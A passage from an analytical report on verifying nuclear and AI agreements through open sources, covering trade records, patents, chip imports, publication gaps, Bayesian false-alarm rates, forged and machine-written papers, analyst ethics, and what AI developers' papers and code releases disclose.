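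One lead shows what purchase records can add to a literature search. The model flagged a company about half an hour from a research laboratory and an enrichment plant. Analysts found no trace of its operations online or in company registers, but it had imported lathes, chemical scrubbers, heat exchangers, ball bearings and spectrophotometers. It had not traded with any known suspect, so the supplier method would have missed it. The United States later acted against two of its foreign suppliers for proliferation. But the shipping descriptions were too vague to establish whether any of the goods were controlled, and they did not show what experiments, if any, the goods were used for.

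Trade records also have gaps in coverage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Proliferation through Trade Data* lists 17 countries in the shipment database of Datamyne, a large provider. Thirteen are in Latin America, and China, Germany and Japan are absent. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists says in Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* that buyers who know about the technique could change their behaviour to avoid it.

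### Predicting risk from national trade

Other researchers have used trade data to estimate the risk that a whole country will seek nuclear weapons. In *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade*, Lee, Lim and Yim (2026) used machine learning, deep learning and traditional econometric models to analyse public trade statistics together with data on the demand for and supply of nuclear technology. They concluded that trade data can help predict proliferation risk.

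Their most important predictor was code 360300, which they describe as explosives for signalling, though in the customs system it covers fuses and detonators. Inorganic bases and reciprocating pumps came next. Code 840120, the isotope separation machinery in the *Nuclear Trade Atlas*, appeared only among the other important items, alongside plastic tubes and alloy steel bars.

Nuclear weapons need detonators, but mines and quarries buy far more of them. The model may have learned to associate detonator imports with certain kinds of industrialising country that are more likely to start a weapons programme. The code would then be useful for prediction, but an analyst could not treat a rise in detonator imports as a sign of weapons research. A national risk score also cannot identify a laboratory missing from a declaration.

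*Investigation of a data-driven hybrid machine learning model for nuclear proliferation risk* (2026) tested a similar approach on 148 countries from 1939 to 2012. The model gave each country a yearly risk score based on trade, politics and economics, identified unusual departures from the expected pattern, and turned the result into a probability of alarm. Its warnings came an average of 1.14 years before the historical event. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.65. If precision and recall were equal, about a third of the model's alarms were false and it missed about a third of the events.

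The study also found that trade related to uranium centrifuges became more important after 1995. Procurement networks were selling centrifuge technology in those years, but better data may explain part of the change. The Harmonized System took effect only in 1988, so trade figures for earlier decades must come from older classifications or be missing.

### Patents on AI methods and on chips

AI companies patent some of their methods, including ones for training models. Google holds a US patent on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training so that the network does not simply memorise its examples. Google also holds one on the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

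The papers on the transformer and dropout both became public well before the patents. Google first filed for a patent on the transformer in May 2017, its researchers posted the paper in June, and the patent office published the application in November 2018. Anyone relying on patents would have learned about the design 17 months after the paper appeared. The dropout researchers posted a preprint in July 2012, several months before the first patent filing. AI researchers can post a preprint within days of finishing an experiment, so the 18-month delay between filing and publication matters more in AI than in nuclear engineering.

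Patents may be even less help with methods that companies keep secret. If a developer patented a better way to train a model, competitors could read the patent and use the method in their own data centres, where the developer would struggle to detect it, so keeping the method secret often makes more sense. Google holds many more patents than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet all three train frontier models, so the number of patents seems a poor measure of how much frontier research a company does.

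Makers of chips and chip-making machines have more reason to file for patents, because a competitor can buy their product and take it apart. Chinese filings have given outsiders some information about work on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the finest features on advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML has long been the only commercial supplier of EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to sell them to China.

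In November 2022 China's patent office published a Huawei application on mirrors and light control for EUV lithography, filed in May 2021. In September 2024 it published an application from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment on generating EUV light, filed in March 2023. Neither company had announced an EUV machine. The filings are reasonable evidence that their engineers were working on these problems, but not that either company had a working light source or a machine that could make chips in volume. The office published both applications about 18 months after they were filed. An AI inspectorate would learn more from them about a country's future chip supply than about its AI research.

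### What chip shipments say about AI research

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes using customs data to look for undeclared data centres. An inspectorate could investigate if a region imported far more AI chips than its declared facilities needed. The comparison only works if states declare their computing facilities, which no treaty yet requires. Wasil and colleagues also note that a state could avoid the check by making its own chips or using older ones.

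AI chips are also hard to identify by customs code. Code 8542.31 covers all kinds of processors and controllers, including those in washing machines. AI chips may also enter a country on circuit boards or inside finished servers, which have different codes. But the price method might work better for AI chips than for pressure transducers, because an advanced AI chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars and most processors cost a tiny fraction of that.

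Even a perfect count of imported chips would mainly show how much research was possible. Suppose a company imports 10,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they could perform

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

According to Wasil and colleagues, developers used roughly that much to train the most powerful models of 2024. The company could therefore have trained such a model in a month. But the import records would be the same if it had spent the month answering customers' questions with an existing model, running thousands of small experiments or forecasting the weather.

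The count is more useful for ruling things out. If a country had only 100 such chips and no other source of computing power, the same training run would take more than eight years. But researchers can rent chips in a foreign data centre over the internet, and customs records would then show the imports in the data centre's country.

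## Missing papers, false alarms and deliberate deception

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov concluded from a gap in the scientific journals that other countries were secretly working on an atomic bomb. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without absorbing a neutron. According to *Georgy Flyorov* (Linda Hall Library, 2026), by the historian of science William Ashworth, Flerov looked through foreign journals for articles on fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He wrote to Stalin that the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must both be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union needed its own programme. The Nuclear Museum also dates his letters, to Stalin and to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, to 1942.

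Flerov was right that American physicists were withholding fission papers. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in the United States, had asked colleagues in 1939 to hold back their fission results, but a group in Paris published anyway. In 1940 American physicists and journal editors agreed on a voluntary system for withholding such papers. That May, Louis Turner of Princeton asked Szilard whether to publish a letter called "Atomic energy from U238", which Turner thought was probably too speculative to do harm. It outlined what became the reactor route to plutonium. Turner withheld the letter, and *Physical Review* printed it in 1946. The US Army was loosening its restrictions that year, and APS News (2024) quotes a 1946 statement that "there is much that can be disclosed at the present time".

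The effect of Flerov's letter is less clear. Ashworth writes that Stalin promptly set up a bomb programme, but Soviet spies had been sending reports on British bomb research since 1941. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the army recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. Flerov was only partly right about Germany. It had a secret uranium project, but Otto Hahn's laboratory in Berlin kept publishing some of its research on the chemistry of fission.

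### When silence is informative

Flerov noticed the gap because physicists had been publishing so much on fission. A review article from January 1940 cited nearly 100 papers from the first year after the discovery. If there had been only two or three papers a year, he could hardly have told a secret programme from a slow period.

The same applies to a single research group. If a group averages *m* papers a year, and the papers appear independently, the chance of a year with none is *e*⁻ᵐ. This is about 0.25% for a group that averages six papers. It is 37% for a group that averages one, so an analyst would learn almost nothing if that group published no papers for a year.

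Even a gap in publications that is very unlikely to be due to chance may have an innocent cause. A professor retires, a grant ends, or an institute changes its name and the database files its papers under the new one. In 1942, radar was an obvious alternative explanation to a bomb programme, since many physicists had left their usual subjects to work on it.

An analyst therefore has to compare two probabilities: how likely the silence would be if the group were hiding work, and how likely it would be if the group had nothing to hide. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem then gives

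odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Before any evidence is considered, the odds that an institute is hiding work depend on how common hidden work is among the institutes under study (the base rate). If hidden work is rare, even a reliable sign of it will mostly turn up at innocent institutes.

### Three calculations

The numbers in these calculations are invented, since nobody has published real ones. Suppose 5 of 1,000 institutes are hiding research that their states should have declared. Software screens all 1,000 for suspicious patterns in their publications and flags 80% of the institutes that are hiding research and 2% of the others.

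The software flags 4 of the 5 guilty institutes and about 20 of the 995 innocent ones, so about five in six flags are false alarms. The flags would still be useful, because checking about 24 institutes is much easier than checking 1,000, but a flag alone would be a poor reason to accuse anyone.

A second, independent kind of evidence would help remove false alarms. If a screen of equipment purchases had the same error rates, it would flag about 3 of the 4 guilty institutes on the list and probably none of the 20 innocent ones. However, requiring both screens to flag an institute would miss about 2 of the original 5 guilty ones. Patents would make a worse second screen because the same engineers often write the patents and the papers, so an innocent oddity in one is likely to recur in the other.

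The other two calculations use the same 1,000 institutes, but the only evidence in them is an absence of publications. One is for a field where most groups publish regularly, and the other is for a field where most publish little.

| | Most groups publish | Most groups publish little |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of silence if an institute is hiding work | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of silence if it is not | 5% | 60% |
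| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 1.5 |
| Silent institutes that are hiding work | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Silent institutes that are not | about 50 | about 600 |
| Chance that a silent institute is hiding work | about 5% | about 0.75% |

Where most groups publish, silence raises the probability of hidden work from 0.5% to about 5%. This might justify a closer look, though 19 of every 20 silent institutes would be innocent. Where most groups publish little, silence raises the probability only to about 0.75%, and an analyst who followed up every case would examine about 600 institutes.

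Nuclear research groups at universities and state institutes tend to publish their work, while commercial AI developers tend to publish less because they often keep their methods from competitors. But a company that makes reactor fuel may publish as little as any AI company, and university AI groups publish a great deal.

Flerov had stronger grounds for suspicion than the 5% suggests because he started from a probability higher than 0.5%. He knew that the countries were at war and that their physicists understood what fission might do. If he had thought beforehand that the chance of a secret programme was 30%, the same likelihood ratio of 10 would have raised it to about 81%.

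### How a state could mislead analysts

These calculations assume that the institutes do not try to defeat the search. A government that expected such a search could tell its secret team to keep publishing harmless or older results. Silence would then be no more likely at a guilty institute than at an innocent one, so the likelihood ratio would fall to 1 and the analyst would learn nothing from it. If American physicists had kept publishing a few dull fission papers after 1940, Flerov might not have noticed anything unusual.

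Scientists can mislead readers without false data by reporting real measurements and leaving out their purpose, as they could have done with the laser test in paper E. This kind of deception takes little effort and is hard to distinguish from the ordinary habit of stressing whichever application pleases a journal or funder.

Authors can also disguise where they work. Scientists at the engineering university of China's missile force, for example, have published as members of a "Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology", a name that hides the military connection. A false address may remove the link between a university group and a weapons institute in a co-author network, or assign the paper to the wrong institution. Analysts can check the author's address in other papers and compare email domains, grant numbers and acknowledgements. But differing addresses aren't always deceptive, since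 many scientists have two employers and some give the address of a laboratory they were visiting.

Fabricating a whole paper is riskier for a state that wants to hide something, because specialists may notice that the results are impossible. It may be more attractive to somebody who wants to make trouble for a rival. A forger could post a preprint under the names of real scientists in another country, describing enrichment tests that never happened. Parada and colleagues point out that states could use AI to forge satellite images, to falsely implicate others or to conceal their own activities, and both motives apply to papers. They also mention a Swedish state agency that hid a government headquarters on aerial photographs by adding trees and fields, so states without secret weapons programmes also alter public information.

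If forgeries become common, a government can also dismiss genuine evidence more easily. When other governments gave the IAEA documents on alleged Iranian weapons research, Iran dismissed them as fabrications. Outsiders can check a journal article much more easily than documents from an intelligence service, because the article has an editor, a submission date and copies in many libraries. A preprint may have only an upload date.

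Planted papers are not a proven problem for safeguards. In the Egyptian and South Korean cases, the states failed to report work or gave the agency wrong accounts of it, and some of the Egyptian scientists had published their work openly. Leaving work out is usually easier than inventing a convincing substitute, so omission will probably remain the bigger problem.

### Machine-written papers

Language models have made it much easier to produce something that looks like a scientific paper. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public record of incidents involving AI. Its entry *AI-Generated Fake Article Exposes Predatory Scientific Journal* (2026) describes how Pascual Diago, a professor at the University of Valencia, had ChatGPT write a nonsensical article, which the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* accepted and published. One bad journal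 is weak evidence about scientific publishing as a whole, but databases that collect papers automatically may well include journals like it.

Invented references are easier to count than invented experiments, because software can check whether the cited work exists. Researchers from Cornell and UCLA found more than 146,000 AI-generated fake citations in scientific papers, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Undermine Scientific Research Integrity* (2026). The Slop News' *Tens of thousands of scientific papers now cite sources that don't exist* reports an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three computer science conferences. In 2025, 2.6% of papers had at least one citation that a language model might have invented, up from 0.3% in 2024. Some of these may be spelling mistakes or badly copied references, and rates in computer science may not apply to nuclear engineering.

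A fake citation shows that nobody checked the reference list carefully, but it does not prove that the experiment is false. An engineer may have done the work and then let a chatbot tidy up the list.

Fake references can mislead analysts looking for missing papers. Suppose an analyst finds a citation to a 2023 article on rotor bearings by scientists at a state institute, but no database contains the article. The state might have had the article withdrawn, or a language model might have made up the citation from real authors' names and a plausible title. The Slop News quotes Joe Shockman, co-founder of Grounded AI, who calls references assembled from pieces of genuine publications "Frankenstein" citations. Once one is in print, other authors may copy it, so the analyst may find several apparently independent references to a paper that never existed.

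Fabricated papers also spread through copying. Brewminate's *GPT-Fabricated Papers Are Showing Up on Google Scholar* reproduces a 2024 study of papers that researchers found by searching for phrases typical of ChatGPT. In about two-thirds of them, authors appeared to have used GPT models without saying so, though this selection means the figure can't be applied to Google Scholar as a whole. Most of the papers were available in several copies on different websites. This finding is more useful for safeguards, because an analyst who counts copies as separate sources would be too confident in a false claim.

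Most people who produce such papers probably want a longer publication list and have no interest in inspectors, but their papers can still create false alarms. If these papers raised the false-alarm rate in the screening example from 2% to 4%, the number of innocent institutes flagged would double to about 40, and only one flag in 11 would be correct.

Analysts who rely on software summaries may be less likely to spot a fabrication. Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* reports that thousands of analysts in the 18 US intelligence agencies use Osiris, a generative AI tool that the CIA built for open-source work. A specialist might notice an impossible pressure reading or a nonsensical diagram in the original paper, but a fluent summary may leave both out.

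### What safeguards analysts could do about it

Open Nuclear Network (ONN), a non-governmental group that analyses public information on nuclear weapons, raised the problem at the IAEA's safeguards symposium in 2022. In *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, Fowler, Bergner and Nitisa (2022) warned that false information, whether spread deliberately or by mistake, could compromise the analysis of open sources, including the scientific literature. They called for a better technical understanding of the risk and for tools to counter it. They also proposed that analysts learn from systematic approaches that governments and organisations had already taken, and use existing tools and platforms to judge whether a source is credible.

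The IAEA's 2022 safeguards symposium ended on 4 November (Open Nuclear Network, *ONN Participates in the 2022 IAEA Symposium on International Safeguards*, 2022), nearly four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The advice to check a source's credibility still holds, but analysts now have to apply it to far more text. The agency holds the symposium only every four years, and Xinhua reported the opening of the next one in November 2026.

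The IAEA has since warned, in its 2024–2025 programme as quoted by Parada and colleagues, that people could misuse generative AI to create fake information in open sources, and it saw a need for common guidelines and validation procedures. Parada and colleagues suggest running AI models alongside the specialists who check open-source information to provide an alternative assessment.

At the IAEA workshop in January 2025, participants listed specially trained AI models, fact-checking tools, regulation and staff training as possible defences against AI-generated disinformation. They also discussed knowledge graphs, which store facts as connections between people, places and things. These can help to validate large amounts of text. A graph might show that the supposed author of a centrifuge paper has no earlier publications, no colleagues and no connection with the institute on the title page.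 The same could be largely true of a new doctoral student, so such a finding would only justify further checks.

Software that detects machine-written text would be a poor substitute for these checks. Many honest scientists use a language model to improve their English, especially if it is not their first language, so a detector might mostly flag real research from non-English-speaking countries. It would also miss a false paper written by a person. To find out whether the experiment took place, analysts are better off checking the laboratory, the equipment and the authors' earlier work than the prose. They could also write to the supposed authors, but a letter about their research can be dangerous for the recipient.

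### The danger to named scientists

Between 2010 and 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four Iranian scientists and engineers, most of whom had links to nuclear work. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's former weapons programme, died in an ambush in November 2020. In June 2025 Israel openly said that it had killed nuclear scientists in its attack on Iran. Its military said the opening strikes killed nine, and its ambassador to France later said at least 14 had been killed. One of the dead was Fereydoun Abbasi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who had survived a bomb attack in 2010.

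There is no public evidence that anyone chose these targets from their scientific papers. Israel had more direct sources, including an archive of Iranian nuclear documents that its agents stole in 2018. Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi had also been on a public UN sanctions list since 2007. After the last of the killings in 2012, an Iranian diplomat claimed that the killers had used the sanctions list and IAEA interviews with scientists. Nobody has publicly substantiated this claim, but it shows why a scientist might see talking to inspectors, or even being named in their documents, as a threat.

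Scientists may also have reason to fear their own governments. If the IAEA asks a state about an undeclared experiment and cites the paper that describes it, officials will know who disclosed the work. The agency can reduce this risk by asking about the place and the process without mentioning the paper, though officials may still guess the source.

Scientists who feel threatened may publish less, or leave out their names and institutes. More innocent groups would then be silent, which would also weaken the method. In the calculation for a field where most groups publish, raising the chance of silence at an innocent institute from 5% to 20% would cut the likelihood ratio from 10 to 2.5. The probability that a silent institute was hiding something would then fall from about 5% to just over 1%.

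### Rules for analysts

Outside analysts can publish what they find, so they must decide whether to do so, a choice IAEA staff mostly don't face. The Stanley Center's *Feeling the Burden* (2022) reports interviews with people who work with open sources about their ethical dilemmas. One described the worry that follows a hasty post on Twitter: "am I endangering someone?" The Stanley Center's *The Gray Spectrum* notes that outside analysts may have no ethical guidance to turn to.

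Mistaken findings can do as much harm as accurate ones. Scientific American reports that amateur investigators blamed innocent people for the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and that others published the identity and address of an innocent man while investigating war crimes in Ukraine. Publishing all 24 names from the screening example would cast suspicion on everyone working at 20 innocent institutes.

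At the 2022 symposium, Open Nuclear Network (ONN) and the Stanley Center proposed a code of ethics for this work. *Navigating Ethical Dilemmas in Open Source Information Analysis* (Laderman, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the code as intended for verification organisations as well as non-governmental groups, and offers a framework for difficult decisions. ONN's *Nuclear Weapons Update December 2022* (2022) says each organisation can adapt the code to its own circumstances, so it is closer to a template than a binding standard.

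Open Nuclear Network's *Code Of Ethics* (2020) tells staff never to ask for information that may endanger a person or an organisation. They must anonymise data that might reveal personal information, but keep the original files intact in case somebody challenges the findings. They must also test their conclusions internally before publication and put accuracy ahead of speed. If an ethical dilemma arises, the director decides what to publish. The code also states that legal access to information "does not translate into an ethical justification to publish". This applies directly to author lists, which anyone may lawfully read.

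Some of these rules are hard to follow together in research on scientific papers. Under the code, staff should publish materials that let others repeat their quantitative research. For a co-author network, those materials would normally be the list of papers. Replacing the authors' names with numbers would then protect nobody, because a reader could rebuild the network from the papers and match each number to a name.

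## What AI papers, preprints and code releases reveal

An analyst checking a declaration of AI research would have many publications to consult. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts about 258,000 English-language AI publications in computer science for 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. But few of them come from frontier AI developers, the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and these developers disclose less about their best models than they did a few years ago.

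### Who builds the models and who writes the papers

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, and universities working alone produced one. But among the 2024 papers whose authors' employers are known, universities wrote 68.1% and companies 11.5%. The company share was about a quarter in the United States and 18% in China.

The number of company papers among each year's 100 most cited also fell, from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. This probably overstates how far companies have withdrawn from publishing. Google alone is named on seven of the 2024 papers, more than the total for all industry, presumably because papers that companies write with universities are counted separately. The 2024 ranking will also change as citations accumulate.

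The count of models is also incomplete. It comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose staff select notable models by hand and keep adding old ones. Stanford HAI's full report gives 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, while its web summary, *Research and Development*, gives 59 and 35.

For someone checking a particular state's declaration, missing addresses would be a bigger problem. The database behind the index lists no country for 39.3% of the 2024 publications, a share that jumped because of changes in how the database collects records, according to Stanford HAI. An analyst who filtered by country would miss about two in five papers. The database also includes no papers in Chinese. The index that appeared in 2026 covers publications only through 2024, whereas an analyst can read a preprint on the day its authors post it. Preprint sites and similar repositories supplied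 about 24% of the 2024 total.

### What developers stopped disclosing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts), the amount of text it learned from (300 billion tokens, or word fragments) and the computation used to train it. In its long technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, OpenAI withheld all three, along with the architecture and the training method, citing competition and safety. It also disclosed that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, about seven months before the public learned of the model.

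Other American developers have since become less open too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without training code and only four came with open-source training code.

Another Stanford group scores companies on 100 indicators of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and that training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The group made several indicators stricter and scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Scores also varied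 widely. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the best companies scored around 75 and the middle group around 35.

Outsiders can often estimate training compute that a company withholds. Epoch AI uses two main methods. One counts the arithmetic:

training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

One method estimates a model's training compute as 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters used for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. For GPT-3 this gives about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, very close to the figure OpenAI published. A second method starts from the number of chips and the training time, as in the example of imported chips, and allows for chips running below their rated speed. If a company discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. This method is the weakest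 for verification, because a company that finds a more efficient way to train would appear to have used more compute than it did.

### Google DeepMind's reported limits

Google DeepMind, which published much of the research behind today's models, has reportedly made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to the *Financial Times*, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers sometimes held papers back for up to six months and blocked others.

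A six-month delay in publication would have little effect on a yearly comparison. Suppose an AI agreement copied the nuclear safeguards calendar, with each year's research declared by the following 15 May. A paper on work from January 2025 that was delayed from June to December would still reach the analyst five months before the declaration. The delay would matter more to an inspectorate that wanted warning of a new capability, since the company could have built and released a model in the meantime. Papers that the company blocks never reach the analyst, and nobody outside the company knows how many there are.

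The reported vetting also depends on content. The scientists described managers holding back work that showed Google's models performing poorly, and Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models was held back too. If so, DeepMind's published papers are a biased sample of its research. They would tend to make its systems look better than they are and leave out whatever competitors could use most.

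### DeepSeek's detailed papers

Chinese developers have often published more. The best-known example is DeepSeek, whose December 2024 report on its V3 model gave enough detail for readers to check the company's figures against each other. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the arithmetic method, that takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek also reported using Nvidia's H800 chips for 2.664 million hours in this stage of training. At their rated speed for 16-bit numbers, the chips could have performed about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. They would therefore have run at about 35% of their rated speed, which is plausible for a large training run.

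This is roughly how an inspectorate would test whether a declaration is correct, and V3 passes. But the test would not catch a company that understated its tokens and chip hours in the same proportion. It also doesn't check whether a declaration is complete. DeepSeek stated that its cost figure left out earlier research and trial experiments, which a rule about AI research would presumably be meant to cover.

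Some of the missing detail came out later. DeepSeek posted a paper on R1, a model that reasons step by step, in January 2025. When *Nature* published a reviewed version in September, the company disclosed for the first time that R1's additional training had cost $294,000 on 512 H800 chips. In the supplementary material, it also acknowledged that staff had used older A100 chips to prepare for that training. DeepSeek disclosed the A100 use eight months after the first version, and might never have done so if the paper had stayed a preprint.

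Chinese companies that describe their models' architecture don't disclose everything, and some disclose more than others. Alibaba releases many of its Qwen models for anyone to download, but it kept the weights (the trained parameter values) of its large Qwen3-Max private in 2025. It said the model had more than a trillion parameters and had learned from 36 trillion tokens, but not how many parameters the model used for each token. Training took about 2 × 10²⁶ operations if it used all of a trillion parameters, or about 10²⁵ if it used one in 20. Commercial motives may explain such choices just as well as government pressure would, and outsiders can't easily tell whether Chinese developers as a group are becoming more secretive.

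DeepSeek was still publishing its designs in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the company's next main model, lists three principal changes from V3, and cites the earlier work behind them, so a reader can trace the origins of most of its parts.

### Mathematics from an unreleased model

A company can publish a model's output while keeping the model almost entirely private. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released or named. The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant.

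OpenAI added summaries of the model's reasoning and some figures on compute. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. An independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the compute, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the compute for individual problems.

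Mathematicians have not yet checked most of the results. Engadget wrote that the panel had confirmed them, but International Business Times reported that the panel had not endorsed them, and Business Standard mentions only that OpenAI consulted the panel. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof.

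Even so, the release would be useful to an inspectorate. If a state had to declare its companies' most capable models, this one would have to be on the list, and the manuscripts would give a rough lower bound on its abilities. Errors in a few of them would hardly change that. The Lean proofs are particularly good evidence because anyone can check them without trusting OpenAI, though a valid proof doesn't establish that a model wrote it without help. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told *Scientific American*, as quoted by Engadget, that claims that one agent solved a problem from one prompt should count as unverified until others can use the model.

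The manuscripts contain almost no information on how OpenAI built the model. The three hours of ChatGPT Pro were spent running the model, and outsiders don't know how many operations an hour of that service takes. Business Standard also mentions an OpenAI statement that the model had solved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training". Even if the training did take under a month, the chip method can't be applied without the number of chips.

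OpenAI had disclosed results from internal models several times before. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It kept the architecture and costs private, although The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that an OpenAI researcher linked the training system to ChatGPT Agent, a product already on sale. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems. In May the company announced a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, again from an unreleased model, and in August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. These disclosures were all voluntary and reported only successes or serious attempts, so they do not show how many other internal models the company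 had.

### What an analyst could have known before o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason this way. Accuracy rose with more of this training and with more computing time for each question. An analyst could have read several papers pointing in this direction by the end of August.

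- In October 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and trained a second model, a verifier, to choose among them. The gain was comparable to making the model about 30 times larger.
- In March 2022 researchers from Stanford and Google described STaR, a method in which a model writes out its reasoning and then trains on the examples that led to the right answer.
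- In May 2023 Hunter Lightman, Cobbe and others at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained a verifier on 800,000 human judgements of single steps, and it picked out correct solutions to 78% of a set of competition problems.
- In August 2024 researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind found that extra computing at the time of answering could, on some problems, let a small model beat one 14 times larger.

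From these papers, the analyst could fairly have concluded that OpenAI was working on step-by-step reasoning and knew that using more computing power when answering could improve its models' answers. Lightman and colleagues wrote that training the model itself with reinforcement learning was "a natural next step", but that they had intentionally left it out of the paper. Lightman and a co-author, Cobbe, later appeared in OpenAI's list of contributors to o1.

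The analyst could not have learned from the papers whether OpenAI had taken that step, at what scale, or how well it had worked. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o. Nothing in the published work implied a jump of that size. The most direct evidence came from journalists. Reuters used sources and documents inside the company to report on a project called Q* in November 2023 and a reasoning project called Strawberry in July 2024. Recruitment also offered some clues.

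The papers also look more revealing in hindsight. In the year before o1, OpenAI also published research on generating video, on using weak models to supervise stronger ones, and on finding interpretable features inside GPT-4. An analyst in August 2024 would have had to decide which of these lines of research was about to produce a new kind of model, when all of them had capable authors and good results. A fair test would give specialists everything OpenAI had published by that date and ask them to rank the lines, but almost every specialist now knows the answer.

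Even after OpenAI released o1, outsiders could not be sure how it worked. Many researchers guessed from the earlier papers that OpenAI had combined a step-by-step verifier with a search through possible solutions. Four months later, DeepSeek reported that R1 had reached similar scores mainly through reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, and listed step-by-step verifiers and tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. OpenAI has not published its method, so the guess may still be right about o1, but the earlier papers had made that combination look more necessary than it was.

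### Code and weights

Published code can reveal work that a company has not announced. On or shortly before 21 January 2026, developers noticed the name "MODEL1" in FlashMLA, a public code library from DeepSeek that helps a finished model generate text quickly on Nvidia's Hopper chips. DeepSeek had released the library in February 2025 as one of five repositories it chose to open, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek announces open source initiative and revealed FlashMLA model* (2025).

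TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly prepares new flagship AI model ahead of Lunar New Year* (2026) reported that MODEL1 appeared alongside "V32", the label for DeepSeek's V3.2 model, and stored and processed data differently. Gülen (2026), in *DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4*, counted 28 mentions of MODEL1 across 114 files. A model caches results for the text it has already read, and PaperAgent, in *Inside DeepSeek’s FlashMLA Update*, found that each block of this cache took 576 bytes in MODEL1 and 656 in V3.2.

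A separate name and data format are good evidence that DeepSeek was developing a different architecture. The code did not show the model's size, its abilities or whether training had finished. The expected mid-February launch date came from earlier press reports.

Some developers went further and guessed that the new model would use two methods from recent DeepSeek papers, mHC (a new way of carrying information from layer to layer) and Engram (a memory module). This is a better test of prediction than o1 because TechNode recorded the guess beforehand. *DeepSeek-V4* lists three main changes: mHC, a form of attention that compresses earlier text, and a training method called Muon. Engram is not among them, so the guess was half right. It also missed the new attention design, which greatly reduces the computation needed to process long texts, although there were signs of changes to attention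 in the FlashMLA code.

Other forecasters relied on different papers. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek's Next Move* treated DeepSeek's research on reading documents as images as a sign that V4 might handle pictures. A company with several lines of research supports several plausible forecasts, and people easily forget the forecasters who picked the wrong paper.

Shared libraries can also give early warning of a new model, because popular software has to support the model before people can run it. In March 2025, code for Alibaba's Qwen3 appeared in a proposed update to Transformers, a widely used library, more than five weeks before the model came out. Alibaba had good reason to reveal the architecture early because it wanted the model to work on release day.

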